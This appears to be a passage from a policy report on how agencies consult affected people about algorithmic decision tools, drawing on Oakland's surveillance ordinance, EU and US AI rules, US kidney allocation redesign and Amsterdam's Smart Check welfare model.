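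The evidence better supports the narrower claim that official records can include a challenge to a system's premise without including an answer to it. An assessor can test for this by looking in the file for a reason that addresses each objection.

### What Oakland's rule achieved

Pandey and Saxena describe Oakland, California, as partly escaping the trap. The city created its Privacy Advisory Commission in 2016, after residents organised against a surveillance centre at the port. The council must consider the commission's advice on a surveillance technology and must also determine that the benefits to the community outweigh the costs and that civil liberties are safe. Annual reports follow.

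Allegheny County chose to consult people about its tool, but the law requires Oakland's council to carry out its review. The city bears the burden of proof, and if officials ignore the procedure, critics can sue, as the group Secure Justice did.

The council can still reject the commission's advice. The ordinance also has an exception for "exigent circumstances", which the campaigners behind it immediately saw as a way around the rule. Pandey and Saxena don't report any purchase that the commission stopped or changed, so the case is evidence of a stronger procedure but not of different decisions. The ordinance covers only surveillance technology, so a county that wanted the same protection for risk scores would have to pass a rule that covers them.

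### Keeping a log of feedback

Most agencies won't pass an ordinance before their next consultation, but they can keep better records. *FeedbackLogs* (Barker, Kallina and colleagues, 2023) proposes a document that tracks each piece of feedback through to a change in the model. The document starts with the state of the data, model and performance measures, then records each consultation, and ends with a summary of the final system. The researchers collected three logs that practitioners had completed for real projects in different industries.

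The sample below uses the invented county's housing score:

| Part of the log | Sample entry |
|---|---|
| Starting point | The model predicts four or more emergency room visits in twelve months, with an AUC of 0.74 |
| Whom the team consulted, and why | Eight shelter residents and two street nurses, to find out whether visits reflect illness |
| What the team showed them | A comic strip that named the predicted event |
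| Feedback | "The sickest man on my round hasn't been to a hospital in two years" (street nurse) |
| Updates considered | (1) Warn caseworkers; (2) count contacts with street medical teams in the target |
| Where and when | Update 2, to the target variable, before the March retraining |
| Why the team chose it | Nurses assessed 300 applicants and found 60 seriously ill; the old model had 15 of the 60 in its top 30, and the new one had 24 |
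| Effect on the measures | AUC for emergency room visits fell from 0.74 to 0.70 |

The last two rows seem to conflict because the team is still measuring the new model against the old target. The new model finds more of the people who are ill but looks worse on that target. Barker and colleagues ask for each update's effect on the project's metrics, so a team that logs a proxy objection should add a measure that doesn't depend on either target, which in this example is the nurses' assessments.

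The template has other gaps. Every record begins with a request from the developers, which leaves no obvious place for an unsolicited letter or a complaint a screener makes mid-shift. Developers explain why they selected an update, but the template has no field for why they rejected one. The two types of update, changes to the model and changes to its surroundings, don't clearly cover withdrawing the model. An organiser can fix the first two problems by accepting entries from anyone and adding a field for rejected proposals.

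### Grading the engagement

Because the agency writes its own log, an outsider needs to check it. In the framework from *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, outside assessors interview the people involved and grade each stage on a four-point scale from "Lagging" to "Industry-Leading", with separate grades for the process and the result. To earn the top process grade on problem formulation, a team must have explored several ways of turning its aim into a technical task, and done preliminary work on each, before choosing one. A county that had considered only emergency room visits could not earn that grade.

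The grades for engagement are easier to inflate. A team reaches the third level by incorporating most of the "useful and valid" input, but the rubric doesn't specify who decides which input is valid. A developer who thinks people misunderstand the model could discard their objections and still score well. The published scale for results also appears to contain a mistake. At the top level, all the stakeholders' input "has not been incorporated", which is presumably the opposite of what the researchers meant. An assessor should correct the wording before using the scale.

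The researchers tried the framework on a public agency's housing allocation tool. They interviewed seven people, including leaders, developers and staff who used the tool, but nobody who needed housing. One staff member thought people who needed housing might not understand the questions. But the questions written for affected communities are very general, such as how the model might affect them, and none mentions the target or the training data. Assessors who used them unchanged would collect the same high-level feedback as the consultation they were grading. They could add one question, naming the predicted event and asking who might need help but never experience it.

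### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act requires a lot of documentation on modelling assumptions, but mainly for regulators. Its high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who is eligible for essential benefits and services, so it would probably cover a housing score. Article 10 requires developers to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". Annex IV also requires them to record the main design choices, the reasons for them and what the system is designed to optimise. Regulators can demand this file, but applicants have no general right to see it. The entry in the EU's public register only has to describe briefly the data used and how the system works.

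Public bodies must also assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. The assessment covers which groups the system could harm, how staff will oversee it and how people can complain. The Act's preamble suggests that public bodies could involve affected groups in the assessment, but the articles don't require it. People must be told when a high-risk system helps make decisions about them, and anyone significantly affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of the system's role. But an explanation of one decision may not mention the target, as an earlier section showed.

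These duties are not yet in force. A 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus, postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for systems in areas such as public benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget's April 2025 memorandum M-25-21 sets minimum practices for federal agencies' "high-impact" AI. These include testing before use, an impact assessment that covers the system's purpose and the quality of its data, a route for appeals, and feedback from end users and the public. Agencies also publish annual lists of their AI uses. The memorandum doesn't bind counties, so it wouldn't govern Allegheny County's own tools. The National Institute of Standards and Technology's voluntary 2023 AI Risk Management Framework recommends that organisations collect and consider feedback from outside the development team.

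Critics can learn from impact assessments and registers that a system exists and what the agency thinks its risks are. The main weakness of these documents is that the agency writes them about its own system. None of these rules requires an agency to explain publicly why it kept a target after someone objected to it, so an organiser has to commit to that separately.

### What an answerable objection needs

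As Liu and colleagues note, the people a system scores can only respond to, appeal or contest its decisions. The organiser has to make sure that someone is required to reply to their objections. In 2019, the Allegheny County Department of Human Services said that input from the development process had informed the final product. Nobody can check such a statement without being told of a particular comment and the change that followed.

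An objection needs to name the specific choice it disputes. "Concerns about data" is too vague to answer. The call screeners' complaint could be entered as "The model predicts removal over two years, but its score sets the default for an urgent decision." The objection also needs to be assigned to one person with the authority to order a test. University researchers built the screening tool, the department sets the defaults and supervisors override them, so a complaint sent to all three groups could easily go unanswered.

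The deadline should fall before a decision the agency already has to make, such as the next retraining or contract renewal. By then the owner should publish a reply that describes the test, its result and the reason for the decision. Suppose the test shows that a version trained to predict removal within 60 days would change the default for 4% of families. The department might keep the two-year target because the longer period identifies children whom callers' reports miss. If the screeners still disagreed, they would know to challenge that claim.

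Finally, someone must have the power to change the model or stop using it. Saxena and Guha (2023) report in *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* that Illinois and Los Angeles County shut down predictive programmes in child welfare, and that Oregon did the same in June 2022. Los Angeles County has since adopted a tool from largely the same researchers who built Allegheny County's, so an agency that stops using a model should also state what would have to change before it could use one again.

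An agency can enforce a deadline by deciding in advance what happens if no reply comes in time. In the screeners' case, the high-risk default could lapse until the department answers. Screeners could still see the score, but it would no longer trigger an investigation by itself. Switching off the whole tool might do more harm, because by the county's figures screeners used to turn away one in four of the highest-risk referrals.

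## Two consultations compared: kidney allocation and Amsterdam welfare checks

Critics of Allegheny County's screening tool mostly had to respond to a model already in use. In two other cases, officials told people a great deal about the design before finalising it. The network that distributes donated kidneys in the United States debated a new formula for ten years with patients present. Amsterdam described its model for checking welfare applications to a council of welfare recipients before scoring any live applications. If feedback stays general because organisers don't show people the modelling choices, people in these two cases should have had more to say about targets and data.

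### Life years from transplant

More than 100,000 people in the US are waiting for a kidney, and a national matching algorithm coordinates about 15,000 transplants a year from deceased donors. David Robinson studied the algorithm's redesign for his book *Voices in the Code* and has described it in a talk for Data & Society, a research institute, and in a panel discussion transcribed under the book's title (Hendrix, 2023). Under the rules of the early 2000s, a healthy young kidney often went to a much older patient, while a young patient got a worn one and would probably need another transplant later.

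To get more benefit from the same supply, the network considered ranking patients by life years from transplant, or LYFT:

LYFT = expected years of life with the transplant − expected years of life without it

Suppose a 25-year-old could expect to live 35 more years with a kidney and 15 without it, and a 55-year-old could expect 16 with it and 8 without. Their LYFT scores are 20 and 8, so the kidney goes to the 25-year-old, although the 55-year-old would die sooner without one. Unlike the invented county's housing score, LYFT at least measures how much the scarce resource would help each person.

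The Scientific Registry of Transplant Recipients, which analyses the system but doesn't run it, simulated who would receive kidneys under LYFT. The share going to patients in their twenties would rise from 7% to 23%, and the share going to patients in their fifties would fall by about half. Patients with few other illnesses would also gain, and Robinson points out that these patients tended to be wealthier and whiter.

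### An objection to the target

In February 2007, hundreds of surgeons, nurses, social workers, transplant recipients and living donors discussed the proposal at an airport hotel in Dallas. The first speaker who was neither a medical doctor nor a PhD was Clive Grawe, a 54-year-old traffic engineer with an inherited disease that gradually destroys the kidneys. Grawe ran marathons and had looked after himself for decades. Under LYFT this would count against him, because he would need a kidney later, at an age when a transplant would add fewer years of life. His daughters had inherited the disease and could expect the same disadvantage.

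Grawe objected to using years gained to decide who should get a kidney, and he could say exactly whom that choice would hurt. He did not dispute the survival predictions themselves. His objection shows that someone without medical training can criticize a target in specific terms, but it is weaker evidence that patients can spot a bad proxy, because survival is a fairly direct measure of the benefit the network intended.

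The network eventually dropped LYFT, which remained the main proposal until about 2009. Robinson sometimes credits the clarity of the simulation for this and sometimes the objections from Grawe and other patients. Their effects are hard to separate because both appeared at the same meeting. Even when a chart shows that people in their fifties would get half as many kidneys, someone still has to argue that this is wrong.

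Participants also had unusual access to information. The network published its rules, invited comments on proposed changes and released detailed annual data on who received transplants. Its current bylaws reserve at least a quarter of the seats on the board that approves the algorithm for transplant candidates, recipients, donors and their families. Robinson used to think publishing the data would be enough to get people involved. He now puts more weight on the people who drew the graphs and wrote the plain-language summaries, work that cost money.

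### The 2014 rule

The network's next idea was to keep everyone's chance of a transplant roughly the same and change only which kidney they got. The best 20% of kidneys would go to the youngest and healthiest patients, and the rest would go to patients close to the donor's age. The network dropped this plan because matching by age appeared to break age discrimination law. The final rule, which took effect on 4 December 2014, kept the special treatment of the best kidneys and went back to allocating the others mostly by waiting time.

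It also changed when waiting time starts. Waiting time used to count from the day a doctor put a patient on the list, which favored people who saw specialists early. It now counts from the start of dialysis, so two patients who begin dialysis in the same month have equal waiting time even if one joins the list two years later. After 2014, the transplant rates of different racial groups on the list moved closer together. Other rules changed at the same time, so the new starting date may not fully explain why the rates converged.

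### What ten years of debate missed

Local zones determined who was offered an organ first, but Robinson found almost no discussion of them in thousands of pages of documents and a series of interviews. When the registry analysed factors that shouldn't affect someone's chance of getting a kidney, the zone had the largest effect. Median waits in some groups of states were more than twice as long as in others. Miriam Holman, a New Yorker who needed a lung, sued over the zones in November 2017. Within days the network replaced the lung zones with circles around the donor's hospital, and it did the same for kidneys in 2021.

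The debate also did not cover a race term in the formula doctors used to estimate kidney function. Patients who aren't yet on dialysis can start earning waiting time when their estimated function falls to 20 or below (a healthy young adult's is about 100). A formula many laboratories used in the 2010s raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients. In the studies behind the formula, Black participants had, on average, better kidney function than others with the same blood test result. Using the term meant assuming this average difference held for each Black patient.

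A Black patient whose estimate would be 18 without the race term gets 20.9 with it, which is too high for waiting time to start. Other patients qualify at 20, but this patient's unadjusted estimate has to fall to about 17.3. For someone who loses two points a year, that is a delay of about 16 months. Counting waiting time from the start of dialysis doesn't restore those months, because they come before dialysis.

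The campaign against the term came mainly from kidney doctors and medical students, and it grew after the 2014 rule took effect. Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston hospital, stopped using the term in 2017. In 2021 a task force of the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a formula without race. The network barred race-based estimates in July 2022. From January 2023 it required hospitals to identify Black patients whose waiting time had started late because of the term, and to apply for corrections.

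Participants in the debate may well have overlooked the term because they received the estimate as a laboratory result, so it didn't look like a choice anyone in the room had made. Lack of expertise can't explain the oversight, since kidney specialists took part throughout and used such formulas at work. An organiser can guard against such oversights by asking whether each feature is calculated by another formula, and what assumptions that formula rests on.

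The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) has since tried asking about priorities before running simulations. In early 2022, 431 people from the transplant community compared pairs of aims, such as placing kidneys efficiently and rewarding waiting time (OPTN, 2022). A committee then chose which scenarios to simulate. Because the aims were fixed in advance, participants would not necessarily have brought up a race term in this exercise either.

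### What Amsterdam's model learned from

When someone applied for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decided whether to pass the application to investigators, who could demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home. From 2019 the city developed a model called Smart Check to take over this first decision. According to Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025), the city wanted to keep people from receiving money they would later have to repay, which would put them in debt. It also hoped to investigate fewer people.

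Trouw, Lighthouse Reports and MIT Technology Review investigated the project together. The main article, the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), describes a model with 15 features, including past benefits, total assets and the number of addresses on file. The city's data scientists trained it on 3,400 past investigations to predict whether an application was "investigation-worthy". The model sent anyone with a score above 0.56 for investigation.

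That target is a proxy outcome. The city cared about serious errors in applications, but the records contained its employees' judgements. The city admitted that the labelling was open to interpretation, according to Lighthouse Reports' technical account, *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. Sennay Ghebreab, a University of Amsterdam researcher whose lab the city consulted, warned that if caseworkers had made more mistakes about one ethnic group, the model could learn that this group committed more fraud.

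The training data also had a records gap. More than half of the cases were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people in practice. The model therefore learned from a group that looked far more suspicious than the applicants it would score.

Members of the public would have had trouble finding out how Amsterdam's model was trained. The city's *Researchworthiness* page in the national Algorithm Register lists the sources of the features and describes the model as trained on "historical data". It doesn't explain that these data were past investigations or how staff decided which cases deserved the label.

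### What the welfare council saw and said

The Participation Council had up to 15 members, who were welfare recipients or represented interest groups, and it advised the city on welfare policy. According to the city's account on openresearch.amsterdam, the developers gave it a detailed presentation at the end of 2021 on the model's purpose, data and parameters, a bias analysis, and the effect on how staff worked. Council members asked questions and later deliberated before giving formal advice. The council met with the city twice more.

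In March 2022 the council advised the city to stop. It said the model discriminated by using year of birth, which treated age as a sign of possible fraud. It also considered the model disproportionate, because the city would run the personal data of many honest applicants through it when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. The council also objected to the city using algorithms on residents' data without transparency or democratic control.

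None of the objections in the city's summary concerned the past investigations or the meaning of "investigation-worthy". Someone may have raised these issues without the city recording it, but their absence fits the city's account of what it presented. The council heard about the features and criticised one of them, but may never have heard how past cases got their labels. Members rejected the whole project even after hearing the details.

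Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member, said the council had wanted to know, "is it to my advantage or disadvantage?" A simulation like the one in Dallas could have helped answer this, for instance by comparing whom the model and caseworkers would each investigate, but the city's list of what it presented doesn't include one. The city ran its main test of the model on recent applications in May 2022, two months after the council gave its advice.

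Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubts that any version would have satisfied the council, because its members had strong feelings about the benefits system. Other benefit recipients seem to share the council's view. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged* summarises research that used Smart Check as its example. In that research, a hypothetical right of appeal raised recipients' trust in AI only slightly and did not change their basic rejection of it.

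### Bias in testing and in the pilot

The May 2022 test showed that the model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag applicants with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. The features did not include nationality, so leaving out a sensitive characteristic hadn't prevented bias. How large the bias looked, and even which group it affected, depended on the measure. These are the figures Lighthouse Reports gives for the original model:

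| Question | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| What share of the group did the model flag? | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| What share of the whole group did it flag wrongly? | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Among people who needed no investigation, what share did it flag? | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Among people it flagged, what share had it flagged wrongly? | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures, but on the last, a flag was more often wrong for a Dutch applicant. City officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This was sensible, but the choice depends on values, and the welfare council could have discussed it using the questions in the left-hand column.

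The developers then reweighted the training data. They gave less weight to non-Western applicants whose cases had been labelled investigation-worthy and more to those whose cases had not, and did the reverse for Western applicants. Suppose 60 of 100 past non-Western applicants had been labelled investigation-worthy. Giving each of those 60 a weight of 0.8 and each of the other 40 a weight of 1.3 reduces the labelled share in the training data from 60% to 48%. On past applications, reweighting almost removed the gap between Western and non-Western nationals. The gap between parents and other applicants grew, but the city had not checked for it.

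Hans de Zwart, a digital rights researcher who advised the city, objected that balancing the results by nationality could still leave groups such as migrant women worse off. The city went ahead with a pilot between spring and summer 2023, scoring nearly 1,600 real applications. This time the bias was reversed, as women were 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch nationals were more likely to be wrongly flagged than other applicants.

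The accounts of how well the model worked are hard to reconcile. The city said it appeared to do better than the old method and produced fewer false positives. Lighthouse Reports found that it led to more investigations, while the share that were justified hardly changed. For example, if 100 investigations become 120 and half are still unjustified, the number of unjustified ones rises from 50 to 60. Lighthouse Reports published the aggregate figures behind its analysis, which the city had calculated for it, so outsiders can check its account more easily than the city's. The reporters think the cut-off was too low for ordinary applicants, a likely result of training on such a suspicious group. A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of flags, but the low cut-off doesn't explain why the bias had reversed.

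Chance may explain some of the reversal. Suppose the pilot covered equal numbers of men and women and wrongly flagged 160 people. A 22% gap would mean 88 women and 72 men, and a fair process could easily produce that split. The city called its bias analysis inconclusive.

### Why the city stopped

Early in November 2023, de Zwart recommended ending the project because it risked automating unequal treatment and the city hadn't shown that it needed the model. Later that month Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman for social affairs, stopped it. The city had required that the model not discriminate unintentionally, and it could not be certain that the model would meet this condition. Groot Wassink later said it would have been very hard to justify a pilot that showed enormous bias. Members of the team had wanted about another year of testing. The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000,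 plus €35,000 on a contract with the consultancy Deloitte.

Applications went back to caseworkers. The city's own analysis had found that caseworkers also wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. Loek Berkers, a data scientist on the project, considers this a weakness in the decision to stop. Van der Vliet agrees that the old process was discriminatory and says the council had always said so, but she wanted the city to deal with the rising cost of living and its own distrust of recipients instead.

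### What participants changed and what tests changed

| | US kidney allocation | Smart Check |
|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Proposed score, simulated results, public rules and annual data | Purpose, data, parameters and a bias analysis; journalists later obtained the model |
| Timing | During the design, over about ten years | About two years into the work and more than a year before the pilot |
| Simulation | Who would gain and lose by age, shown before the decision | Tests on recent applications, after the council's advice |
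| Expertise | Doctors, data scientists and a separate analysis organisation | Members' knowledge of welfare, with the developers explaining the model |
| Power to refuse | A share of board seats, without a veto | Advice the city could reject |

Patients helped defeat LYFT, and the simulation gave them and the committees specific results to argue about. Patients' role in the later changes is less clear. An anti-discrimination law ruled out matching by age, a lawsuit ended the zones, and doctors and medical students led the campaign against the race term.

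In Amsterdam, the welfare council's advice led the developers to use fewer features and to leave out age. The test results led them to reweight the data, and the pilot results led the alderman to stop the project. On openresearch.amsterdam, the city describes citizen participation as crucial and says that the city council's eventual concerns reflected those of the welfare council. But the city had continued for 20 months after the welfare council told it to stop, and nothing in the record suggests that the March 2022 advice would have ended the project if the pilot had shown no bias. Van der Vliet and her colleagues warned of discrimination before the city found it, which is evidence that they judged the risk well, but not that they influenced the decision to stop.

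The removal of age also shows how an agency can act on a specific objection without acting on the larger one. The city's *Guidelines for citizen participation on AI* on openresearch.amsterdam list changes to an algorithm's variables as one possible result of consulting citizens, and add that some decisions will go against their input. The welfare council got the variables changed, but its objection to the whole project had no effect until the alderman reached the same conclusion for his own reasons.

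Both groups were also better prepared than most people an agency might consult. Grawe could explain his disease and the proposed score to a room of specialists, and van der Vliet had spent decades campaigning for women on welfare. A shelter resident with 90 minutes and no earlier involvement might need much more help to object as precisely.

Amsterdam's city council abolished the Participation Council on 24 January 2024, before confirming the end of Smart Check that April. The published decision (Gemeente Amsterdam, 2024) cites an evaluation that found the participation system wasn't working properly, and doesn't mention Smart Check. Until a replacement was ready, the city planned to consult organisations that represent welfare recipients, but no regulation set out how.
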